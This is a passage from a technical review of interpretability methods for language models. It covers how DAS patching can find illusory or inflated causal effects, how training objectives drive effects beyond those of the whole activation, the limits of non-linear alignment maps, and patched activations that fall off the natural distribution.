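We can still describe $v_{\text{MLP}}$ as part of a distributed representation if we assume that the layer contains two signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Researchers have found whole components that work against each other, such as negative heads, which suppress the answer that other heads promote. It also isn't obvious that we should prefer explanations in terms of components to explanations in terms of subspaces.

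Makelov and colleagues nevertheless consider cancellation the less likely explanation, because strong features that almost exactly cancel seem unlikely to be common. Circuits also tend to be sparse, meaning that most components, including most MLP layers, play no significant part in a given task. If every MLP layer between A and B contains a direction like $v_{\text{MLP}}$, treating all of them as genuine would make every one of those layers part of the circuit. They conclude that at least some of the directions must be illusory, but don't claim to rule out any particular layer.

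Cancellation would be surprising if the layer computed the two signals independently, because its weights would have to be finely tuned to keep them equal and opposite on every prompt. But the signals along the two diagonals of the three-unit network cancel automatically, because $h_2$ is always 0 and we can write 0 as $a - a$ for any $a$. Their cancellation is therefore not a coincidence, and it gives us no reason to reject the description. However, we also learn nothing new about the network from the description, since we could apply it to any component with a disconnected and a dormant direction. Negative heads are different because each is a separate component with its own weights and its own measurable effect. There is no comparable evidence for two separate signals in the layer 8 MLP.

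The argument from sparse circuits is partly circular, because researchers usually identify a circuit's components by patching or removing whole components, which would miss two signals that cancel inside one component. Wu and colleagues' results on attention heads also suggest that more components contribute than a sparse circuit would include. Even so, it's hard to believe that an MLP layer takes part in every task whose signal happens to pass it. The random MLP makes this even harder to believe, because it shows that a layer can contain a direction like $v_{\text{MLP}}$ without having learned anything.

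### Are component boundaries privileged?

Much of the case against $v_{\text{MLP}}$ depends on treating the MLP layer as a unit. A rotation like the one in the three-unit network would have to mix the layer's hidden activations with activations outside it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we allow such mixtures, calling the direction illusory becomes much harder to defend.

The mathematics doesn't rule them out. Let $s$ be the residual stream that bypasses the MLP and $h$ the layer's hidden activations. The stream after the layer is

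$$s + W_{out}h = \begin{pmatrix} I & W_{out} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} s \\ h \end{pmatrix}.$$

Later layers therefore receive $s$ and $h$ through a single matrix, as the output of the three-unit network receives all three hidden units through one set of weights. We could rotate the combined space and adjust the matrix to match without changing the model's output.

Any reason to prefer the usual boundaries must therefore come from how the network computes these numbers. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately to produce $h$, while $s$ bypasses that function. A rotated coordinate would combine values that went through the function with values that did not, and we would have to undo the rotation to explain where the coordinate came from. This is a fairly good reason, but it is one of simplicity and convenience, like the different roles of heads and MLP layers that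 Makelov and colleagues point to.

Boundaries between individual heads are harder to justify. The best direction for name position in layer 8 spans many heads, and a search restricted to any one of them finds almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues need a boundary around the MLP to reject $v_{\text{MLP}}$, but the direction they accept, $v_{\text{resid}}$, does not belong to any one head or MLP layer.

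### What "the true mechanism" could mean

Calling some explanations illusory implies that others are true, but Makelov and colleagues admit that a true mechanistic explanation is difficult to define. Wu and colleagues rely on causal abstraction, in which a simple program explains a network if intervening on the program's variables has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding parts of the network. Whether the effects match depends on which interventions are chosen. Several programs, or several placements of one program's variables in the network, can match equally well, as in the three-unit network. If patching $v_{\text{MLP}}$ had always produced the counterfactual output, $v_{\text{MLP}}$ would be a correct placement of the variable for those patches, regardless of what the layer does when it isn't patched.

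Makelov and colleagues ask how the order of the names affects the answer when nobody intervenes. The whole-layer patch is more relevant to this question because it gives the MLP the exact activation it would have had with the names in the other order, and leaves the signal that bypasses the MLP unchanged. The answer changes very little, and in the wrong direction. This result doesn't depend on which basis we choose inside the layer, but it does depend on accepting the layer as a unit.

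Under both positions, patching $v_{\text{MLP}}$ gives us partial control over the answer, even though the model doesn't normally use that direction to choose it. Inferring the model's normal mechanism from this control is a mistake, and "illusion" seems a fair word for that mistake when the aim is to find where a model computes something. It matters much less to someone who only wants to change the output.

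Wu and colleagues say that well-established examples of the effect would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". That is also accurate, since the Name Movers would respond to the signal if the MLP layer wrote it. But they would respond to the same signal from a random MLP, so the structure that makes the patch work is mostly in the residual stream and the later heads. It would still be a mistake to say that the order of the names is located in the layer 8 MLP.

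How often strong effects occur is a separate question that neither side settles. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the effect in two tasks, but their general argument doesn't determine how large it is. Wu and colleagues accept that the geometry is common but don't estimate how often it misleads a search. Direct measurements date from 2026.

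## How training objectives select subspaces with inflated effects

In GPT-2 small, both directions that DAS learned, $v_{\text{MLP}}$ and $v_{\text{resid}}$, had a larger effect than the whole activation each belonged to. This was a reason to suspect $v_{\text{MLP}}$, but $v_{\text{resid}}$ looked genuine by the other tests.

In published benchmarks, too, patching a single direction can score higher than patching the whole activation. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares methods for finding directions on 29 linguistic tasks, and DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges et al., 2024) reports a score of 109.8% for a single direction, on a scale where patching the whole activation gives 100%.

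A direction learned by DAS can have a larger effect than the whole activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that this excess comes mostly from the objective that trains the direction. Another explanation is that DAS may isolate the variable more cleanly, leaving out whatever interferes with it.

### The effects of the parts add up

Let $z$ be the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. Let $w$ be the gradient of $z$ with respect to the patched activation, taken midway between its base and source values. To first order, which means treating $z$ as linear over the range of the patch, moving the activation by a vector $m$ changes $z$ by $w \cdot m$. A patch along a direction $d$ of length 1 moves the activation by $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, where $\Delta$ is again the difference between the source and base activations, so its effect is

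$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

Patching the whole activation moves it by $\Delta$ and has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are orthogonal directions that span the activation space, then

$$\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta,$$

because $w \cdot d_i$ and $d_i \cdot \Delta$ are the coordinates of $w$ and $\Delta$ in this basis. So one direction has a larger effect than the whole activation exactly when the effects of the remaining directions sum to a negative number.

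A subspace found by DAS can have a larger effect than the whole activation even when DAS leaves out nothing that interferes. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. Let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does the direction $(1, 0)$, which contains the entire difference between the prompts. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction orthogonal to it has an effect of −0.207. Patching the halfway direction moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, on which the two prompts don't differ, and patching the orthogonal direction moves it back by the same amount. The negative effect exists only because we split the activation this way.

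### The largest possible effect

For a single pair of prompts, we can work out how large the effect of one direction can get. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, and let $d$ lie in their plane at an angle $\varphi$ from $\Delta$ towards $w$. Then

$$e(d) = \|w\|\|\Delta\|\cos(\theta - \varphi)\cos\varphi = \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|\|\Delta\|\,\big(\cos\theta + \cos(2\varphi - \theta)\big).$$

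This is largest at $\varphi = \theta/2$, midway between the two vectors, where it equals

$$e_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\|\Delta\|\big).$$

Tilting $d$ out of the plane shrinks both dot products, so no other direction has a larger effect. The maximum equals the effect of the whole activation only if $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way; otherwise it is larger.

In the three-unit network, $w = (0, 2, 1)$, and $\Delta = (2, 0, 2)$ for a base input of 1 and a source input of 3. Patching all three units has an effect of $w \cdot \Delta = 2$, which changes the output from 1 to 3. The best direction has an effect of

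$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(2 + \sqrt{5}\cdot\sqrt{8}\big) \approx 4.16,$$

so the output overshoots to 5.16. This direction is roughly $(0.44, 0.55, 0.71)$. Patching it raises $h_2$ from 0 to 1.26, although $h_2$ is 0 on every input.

The suspect direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of 2, the same as the whole state, so it has no excess in the full network. But if we treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as one component, the difference is $\Delta = (2, 0)$ and the gradient is $w = (0, 2)$. The whole component then has no effect, so the direction's entire effect is excess. Because $w$ and $\Delta$ are orthogonal, the formula reduces to the equal-weights lemma, with a maximum of $\frac{1}{2}\|w\|\|\Delta\| = 2$.

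DAS needs one direction for many pairs of prompts. The average effect is then $d^\top M d$, where $M$ is the symmetric part of the average of $w\Delta^\top$. It can take any value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M$, and the average effect of the whole activation is the sum of all the eigenvalues. If every pair has the same gradient, up to a scale factor, the formula for a single pair still applies, with an appropriately weighted average of the differences in place of $\Delta$. The largest effect of one direction, as a multiple of the effect of the whole activation, is then

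$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

for any angle below 90 degrees.

In some tasks, patching a single direction cannot have a larger average effect than patching the whole activation. Suppose that one pair has $w = \Delta = (1, 0)$ and another has $w = \Delta = (0, 1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1 on each pair, but no single direction has an average effect above one half. The name-completion task with many different names is similar, because each pair of names has its own gradient.

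### What each objective rewards

The network and the prompts fix the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction falls. Some objectives, such as the logit difference that Makelov and colleagues trained on, keep rewarding larger effects. The cross-entropy loss of ordinary DAS does too, because it reaches zero only when the patched model assigns the source answer a probability of 1, and the probability is rarely that high even on the source prompt. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss after the patch has had the full effect of switching prompts.

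Other objectives have a target effect. A squared error, for instance, penalises an effect above the target as much as one equally far below it. To first order, the effect can match the target only if the target lies within the range.

Many older methods choose a direction from the activations without using the effect of the patch, for example by subtracting the average activation on one class of prompts from the average on the other. If the prompts always differ along one line, this gives the direction of $\Delta$, and substituting $d = \Delta/\|\Delta\|$ into the formula gives an effect of exactly $w \cdot \Delta$. The gradient direction, $d = w/\|w\|$, gives the same value. A direction has to combine $\Delta$ and $w$ to exceed this value, and nothing pushes a method toward such a combination unless it is rewarded for a larger effect.

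### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these predictions on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma-2 families. They used 90 tasks, including grammatical agreement, sentiment, factual recall and name completion. They began with the readout, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. The model computes its logits from this vector alone, so replacing all of it with its source value has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. They call this the total effect, $T$.

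For each task and model, single directions were trained with several objectives, starting from the same three random directions each time. Of the 1,168 combinations of task and model, 1,124 contained a direction with an effect significantly above $T$. Training with cross-entropy found such a direction in 1,096 of those 1,124 combinations. The median effect of the directions trained with cross-entropy was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. Training with a squared error whose target was $T$ produced effects a median of 3.0% away from $T$. Training to match the source run's entire distribution over next tokens produced a median effect of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$ in each model.

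The angle formula was also accurate. In tasks where every pair contrasts the same two answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the activation was 79.7 degrees, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 times $T$. The angle, measured on the training pairs before any direction was trained, predicted the largest effect on test pairs with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6% per model, excluding Gemma-2. So at the readout, most of the change between two prompts lies in directions that hardly affect the choice between the two answers. A direction halfway between the gradient and the average change can use this change to move the answer, much as $v_{\text{MLP}}$ uses differences in the null space.

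Cross-entropy fell short of $T$ mainly on prompts built around the word "ever". The base answer in these prompts was always "ever", and the models already gave it a probability of less than 1%. Most of the possible gain in log odds came from lowering that probability further, which barely reduces the cross-entropy loss.

A second difference between the prompts could still explain part of the excess. In the agreement tasks of *CausalGym*, for example, the source and base prompts differ in both the subject's number and the noun itself ("senators" against "minister"). If changing the noun counteracted the effect of changing the number, patching the whole activation would have a smaller effect than patching number alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs that differ only in number. Cross-entropy still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations of task and model, and changing only the noun had no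 effect on average.

Overfitting doesn't explain the excess either, since all these effects were measured on test pairs. Training with cross-entropy gave an effect above $T$ in all 13 models tested on new sentence templates for the name-completion task with two names, and in 223 of 224 cases on new factual prompts. Using a different sentence construction in the test was the only change that often removed the excess, mainly in cases where no direction had an effect above $T$ any more.

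Using more dimensions or larger models doesn't reduce the inflation. In tasks with two fixed answers, subspaces of up to 64 dimensions had about the same effect as single directions. In the name-completion task with twenty names, the effect of a single direction was only 0.15 to 0.23 times the total effect $T$, but the effect of 16-dimensional subspaces exceeded $T$ in every model. Within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the effect of cross-entropy DAS relative to $T$ was 16 to 29% larger in the largest of three models than in the smallest.

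### Inside the network

At earlier layers, the rest of the prompt can still influence the answer, so patching one position usually has less than the total effect. For these layers, the reference is the measured effect of patching the whole residual stream at the same layer and position. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the last token of each word or phrase at every second layer of the six smallest models, across up to 78 tasks. This gave 18,221 sites that a difference between the prompts could reach.

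Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of these sites, or about 90%. At those sites, the median excess was 0.14 times $T$.

They also used a more generous reference, because a position might matter only in combination with another. They patched each position together with one other word or phrase in the same layer, measured how much the position added, and used the larger of this and its effect alone. Even by this measure, the whole activation had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites. DAS still found a working direction at 4,300 of them (93%).

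The search almost always succeeded where patching the whole activation did nothing, but the effects were mostly weak. The median effect at the 4,300 sites was 0.04$T$, and nine in ten were below 0.43$T$. All these patches were in the residual stream, but a single word in the middle of a prompt is not the kind of bottleneck that Makelov and colleagues recommend, because the signal can reach the output through other positions.

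We could again describe each of these sites as containing two signals that cancel, but only if the signals summed to nearly zero almost everywhere. By the more generous measure, the upper confidence limit on the effect of the whole activation had a median of only 0.001 times $T$.

To test whether the objective is responsible here too, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the target of the squared error. When the target was $T$, the trained subspaces had effects that exceeded those of the whole activation by a median of 0.09 times $T$, close to the 0.11 for cross-entropy. When the target was the effect of the whole activation at the same site, their effects stayed near that value across sites. The same site can therefore yield quite different effects depending on the target, as expected when a loss trains the effect toward that target. This means the size of a trained effect can't measure how much the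 network uses the site.

A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation even without training on patches. Summed over sites, the average difference between the two classes of prompts had 0.88 times the effect of the whole activation, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction midway between these two directions had 2.11 times the effect.

### How a direction can redirect attention

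Much of the excess effect inside the network depends on attention. A patched word affects the answer only if later positions attend to it, and the patch can change how strongly they attend.

A head's attention to a position depends on a score, which the head computes from the residual stream there. Let $a$ be the gradient of this score. To first order, patching the whole activation changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, while patching a direction $d$ changes it by $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. This has the same form as before, so the largest possible change is

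$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(a \cdot \Delta + \|a\|\|\Delta\|\big).$$

Some direction can still raise the score even if $a \cdot \Delta = 0$, meaning that the prompts don't differ in anything that affects it. If a head gives a word 1% of its attention, raising that word's score by about 4.6 increases this to 50%, as long as the scores of the other words stay the same.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the role of attention by repeating each patch with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run. This removed 58% of the excess, summed over all sites, but only 10% of the effect of patching the whole activation. At the sites where patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, fixing the weights removed 75% of the effect of DAS.

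In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source prompt expresses the opposite opinion. Patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produces 0.09 times the total effect, while patching only the direction that DAS learned produces 0.86 times. With attention fixed, the effect of the learned direction falls to 0.09. Fixing attention changes nothing at the readout, because no attention layer follows it.

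The share of the DAS effect that depends on attention varies with the task. Fixing attention removed well over half of the effect in tasks that link distant parts of a sentence, such as "no" and a later "any", but only about a fifth in agreement tasks. The formula for a single head describes the next attention layer accurately, but it predicts where attention matters most no better than simple measures do, such as the size of $\Delta$.

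### Rescoring CausalGym

*CausalGym* scores each method by how far its patches shift the log odds. It takes the method's score at its best word or phrase in each layer, then averages over layers. Its baseline patches the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided every published score by this baseline. Across nine sizes of Pythia, the median ratio for DAS ranged from 2.1 to 3.1. DAS beat the baseline in 251 of 261 comparisons, compared with 112 of 1,740 for the other methods combined.

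The benchmark's released code mistakenly swapped the token positions of the base and source prompts in 19 of the 29 tasks, which put some simple methods at a disadvantage. When five model sizes were rerun with the corrected code, the difference between class averages rose from 58–78% of the baseline to 96–98%, close to the theoretical value. DAS remained at 1.9 to 3.7 times the baseline.

DAS's lead could still be legitimate if DAS found better places to patch. A reproduction of the benchmark's results in six models tested this by patching the whole activation at the places where DAS did best. This had about the same effect as patching the whole activation at the places where that method did best. Nearly all of DAS's lead was therefore excess over the effect of patching the whole activation at the same places.

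The comparison supports much of what researchers had concluded from DAS. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had used DAS to trace how information about the negation moves from word to word in sentences like "No farmer that … has". Patching whole activations in Pythia-1b gives a similar path. The largest effect is at "No" up to layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at "has" up to layer 8, and at the main verb after that. But DAS also finds directions at "No" in layers 6 to 8 with 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while patching the whole activation there has at most 0.06 times the total effect.

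*CausalGym* includes a safeguard, a control task with arbitrary labels. Subtracting the control score from the ordinary score gives a method's selectivity. By this measure, DAS was no better than the baseline on the median task in seven of the nine model sizes. A control task can thus correct a ranking of methods, but it can't show whether a given word in a given layer carries the signal.

The 109.8% score for sentiment is weaker evidence of an effect above 100% than it first appeared. Tigges and colleagues' code trained the direction at one word and then patched it at every position, so training never optimised the patch that produced the score. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran it and obtained 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. In seven models, no score was reliably above 100%, although Pythia-410m reached 198.8%, and its excess over 100% was within the uncertainty only because of a correction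 for the small number of prompts.

Interchange accuracy, which Wu and colleagues prefer, can also be inflated. At the sites inside the network where DAS had a significant excess, the median accuracy of DAS was 0.33, compared with 0.16 for patching the whole activation. But accuracy can't show an excess when both patches succeed on every pair.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with the whole activation at the same site:

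1. Measure the effect of patching the whole activation, alone or together with one other word or phrase, with a confidence interval. At the readout, this is simply the total effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it. If the ratio is significantly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as additional evidence about the site.
3. If the whole activation has no significant positive effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

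They also recommend repeating the patch with attention fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. Their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B show how the interpretation changes (effects are multiples of $T$):

| Site | DAS | Whole activation | DAS with attention fixed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | no excess |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 | no excess |
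| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | excess, mostly through attention |
| readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | excess, not through attention |
| "very", layer 12 (another prompt) | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 | no evidence that the network uses the site |

Judged by DAS alone, "cherished" in layer 10 looks more important than "sweet" in layer 2. Patching the whole activation reverses the order.

The check measures the size of an effect but does not identify illusions. $v_{\text{resid}}$ has an excess, yet there is good evidence that the S-Inhibition heads write to that direction and the Name Movers read from it. Conversely, the suspect direction in the three-unit network has no excess if we compare it with the whole hidden layer. The check doesn't replace the split test or the circuit analysis in GPT-2 small, which were designed to show how a direction works.

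The ratio also depends on the choice of site, because the reference is the effect of the whole activation at that site. For the same reason, it can't show whether an MLP layer is the right unit of analysis. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction, since the whole activation at a site may carry more than one relevant signal.

### Limits of the first-order theory

The comparison with the whole activation uses only actual runs of the model, so it doesn't depend on the theory. The theory explains why an excess occurs, and it is much more accurate at the readout than elsewhere. At the readout, the first-order value for the whole activation differed from $T$ by a median of 0.05 to 3.8%, depending on the model. The main exception was Gemma-2, which compresses large logits with a nonlinear function. In 47 of 71 tasks, its best direction had a larger effect than the theoretical maximum.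 When the compression was removed, this didn't happen in any task.

Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 of the 18,221 sites, mostly where its effect depended on attention, so the prediction is not an upper limit. Predicted and actual excess were only moderately correlated across sites, with an average rank correlation of 0.62, which makes the prediction a rough guide to where large effects are possible.

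Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only base models, not instruction-tuned ones. Inside the network, they trained only single directions, not larger subspaces. They tested the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on only three tasks. Their reference could also miss a signal spread over three or more words, or over the earlier tokens of one phrase. Some apparent excesses may therefore be real contributions that only appear when several positions change together.

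### Non-linear alignment maps

DAS can find an excess even though it is restricted to rotations of the activation space. Causal abstraction, the framework behind DAS, doesn't require this restriction. We could transform the activation with any invertible function $\phi$, replace some of the coordinates with those of the source, and apply $\phi^{-1}$. A search could then find variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but it would also have far more freedom.

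Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer, so every activation identifies its input.
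- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the theorem applies so broadly. If an activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated function $\phi$ can recover any variable of any algorithm from it. And if some activation produces each answer, the inverse of $\phi$ can map the patched coordinates to an activation that produces the required answer. The calculation that we want to attribute to the network then takes place in $\phi$. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find such a function.

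In practice, training often finds a map with high interchange accuracy. In one experiment, an invertible neural network replaced the rotation in DAS. On the name-completion task in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't perform the task. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map achieved near-perfect interchange accuracy throughout training.

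Flexible maps can also erase differences that a linear search detects. In small networks trained on the equality task, DAS with a rotation worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which seems to show where the network represents the two equality relations. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. For another algorithm, which stores only the first object, accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists for this algorithm too, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that theirs was not flexible enough to express it.

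Rotations gave more sensible results in the name-completion task, where their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. Sutter and colleagues say that this intuitively favours linear representations, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. But the rotation's interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts, so the rotation may have learned part of the task itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results offer another possible explanation, because a direction with an excess effect can push the answer further than the source prompt would.

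Testing on new data can reveal memorisation, but not the excess effect of a single direction. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low, which showed that the map had memorised its training data. The excess effect of a single direction persists on new names and prompts because it comes from the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, which is much the same for all of them.

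## When interventions move representations off the natural distribution

Patching along a direction that DAS trained for a large effect can move the activation in directions in which the two prompts don't differ. The resulting activation may be one that neither prompt produces, and perhaps no prompt would. In November 2025, Grant and colleagues showed that several common interventions produce such activations, and tried to work out when this undermines researchers' conclusions. They call a patched activation divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that ordinary inputs of the intended class produce. For the landmark patch, the intended class is landmarks in Paris.

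### States assembled from two runs

Patching mixes numbers from two runs of the network. Suppose a layer represents a landmark's city along one direction and its country along another. If we patch only the city direction from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, the activation combines Paris with Italy. Each value is ordinary, but no landmark in the dataset produces both, so we don't know what the later layers will do with the combination.

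Patching a whole component keeps that component's activation on the natural distribution, because the network produced the replacement activation on another input. But the component now holds values for the Eiffel Tower while other parts of the network still hold values for the Colosseum. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows that, as a result, the effect patching attributes to one component also includes interaction effects that depend on the states of other components.

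Suppose two components have activations $a$ and $b$, both 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input, and the output is $a + b + 2ab$. Patching $a$ from the source run into the base run raises the output from 0 to 1. Patching $a$ from the base run into the source run lowers the output from 4 to 1. The second effect is three times as large because $b$ is 1 in the source run, so changing $a$ also changes the interaction term $2ab$ by 2.

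Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction effects scale with the distance between the original and patched activations, and that they are negligible if the model is nearly affine (linear apart from a constant) between the two. The three-unit network has a different problem. It is exactly linear, so it has no interactions, but a patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ still gives the right output through a unit that natural inputs never activate.

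### A patch that leaves a circle

Grant and colleagues prove that for most shapes of the natural set, some patches have to leave it. Their simplest case has two coordinates. Suppose the activations of a class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Write the source activation as $c + u$ and the base activation as $c + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are no longer than $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives

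$$\hat{h} = c + (u_1, v_2),$$

whose squared distance from the centre is $u_1^2 + v_2^2$. The patched activation is outside the disc whenever this exceeds $r^2$.

In a disc with centre (4, 4) and radius 2, the source (6, 4) and the base (4, 6) both lie on the edge. The patch combines them into (6, 6), which is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ from the centre, or $\sqrt{2}$ radii. This is the worst case, since neither $u_1^2$ nor $v_2^2$ can exceed $r^2$.

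The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are. If we draw both activations uniformly from the disc, only about 9.5% of patches land outside it. If the activations instead lie on the circle, almost every patch lands off the circle.

Patching is guaranteed to keep activations inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. Each of these values occurs in some activation in the set. If patching never leaves the set, we can start with an activation that has the first value we want and patch in the others one at a time, so the set must contain the resulting combination. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes whose sides line up with the patched coordinates have this property, which rules out tilted boxes and balls. Some non-convex sets also have it, such as the four corners of an upright square.

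A patch is sure to stay within the natural set only when the value of one coordinate places no restriction on the others. DAS learns its own coordinates, so if the natural set is a box, it could in principle align them with the box's sides. Coordinates for a landmark's city and country would still fail this condition, because most combinations of city and country don't exist.

### Divergence in language models

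Grant and colleagues then measured three kinds of intervention in language models:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. They replicated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how models bind entities to their attributes, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 contexts and four token positions in every layer.
- **Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction** replaces an activation with an approximation to it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. They compared 2,000 reconstructions in layer 25 of the same model with natural activations.
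- **Boundless DAS** patches a learned subspace. They used 1,000 patched activations from the original experiment with this method, in which a Llama-based model judges whether a price lies between two bounds.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points must travel to match another. For each patched activation, they found a natural activation that the intervention should have imitated. The distance between these targets and the other natural activations gave a baseline for ordinary variation. All three interventions produced distances above this baseline. They plot the distances as bars without listing the values, along with seven other measures, such as the distance to the nearest natural activation.

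Mean-difference patching can cause divergence even though it only shifts activations by a fixed vector. The shift moves one class's cloud of activations exactly onto another's only if the two clouds have the same shape. Otherwise, some activations land outside the target cloud even though the averages match. Stronger steering can push them further out, and Grant and colleagues point to experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

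These results show how far interventions move activations, but not how often those interventions lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score the answers of other models), cites Grant and colleagues for the claim that "a non-trivial fraction of large patch effects are spurious". They report no such fraction and state that divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid.

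### When divergence is harmless

The simplest harmless intervention changes an activation only within the null space of the next weight matrix. In the introductory null-space example, the activations (3, 1, 1) and (8, 6, −4) were far apart, but the matrix mapped both to (4, 2). If only the output matters, it makes no difference whether (8, 6, −4) ever occurs naturally.

Grant and colleagues extend this idea from one matrix to all the remaining layers. Let $f$ be the function that these layers compute from an activation $h$. The behavioural null space at $h$ is the set of changes that leave the output the same:

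$$\{v : f(h + v) = f(h)\}.$$

Despite its name, the behavioural null space need not be a subspace. Suppose the later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate. If the coordinate is 6, subtracting 4 doesn't affect them, but subtracting 8 does because it changes the sign. If the coordinate is 2, even subtracting 4 changes the sign. So the same change can be in the behavioural null space for one activation and outside it for another, which can't happen with the null space of a matrix.

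The sign-only case also shows that a patch along a direction the network uses can produce an unnatural representation and still be harmless. Suppose two variables, $z_a$ and $z_b$, rise together, with values (1, 2) on one input and (3, 6) on another. Suppose also that $z_b$ affects the output only through its sign. Patching $z_b$ from the first input into the second gives (3, 2). This pair never occurs naturally, but $z_b$ is still positive, so the output stays the same.

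A patch can change the answer and still be harmless in this sense. Grant and colleagues simulated ten classes whose centres form a grid, with −1 or 1 on the first axis and a whole number from 0 to 4 on the second. Within each class, the two coordinates are positively correlated. If the source is (1.1, 0.1), from the class at (1, 0), and the base is (−1.1, −0.1), from the class at (−1, 0), then patching the first coordinate gives (1.1, −0.1). This point is unusual for the class at (1, 0) because its first coordinate is above the centre's and its second is below. But it is much closer to that centre than to any other, so a network with sensible decision boundaries will classify it correctly.

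### A hidden pathway that gives the expected answer

Divergence becomes a problem when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. This is a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but influences the output after an intervention. They demonstrate this with a network that takes an activation $h$ with four coordinates and computes three hidden units:

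$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. Mean-difference patching therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to a class-B activation to turn it into class A.

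| Activation | $h$ | $(u_1, u_2, u_3)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

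Both patches give the expected output, class A, but the first does so entirely through $u_3$, which is 0 on all four natural activations. This patch moves $h_4$ to −0.5, below any natural value, which makes the input to $u_3$ positive. The two units that normally identify class A both stay at 0.

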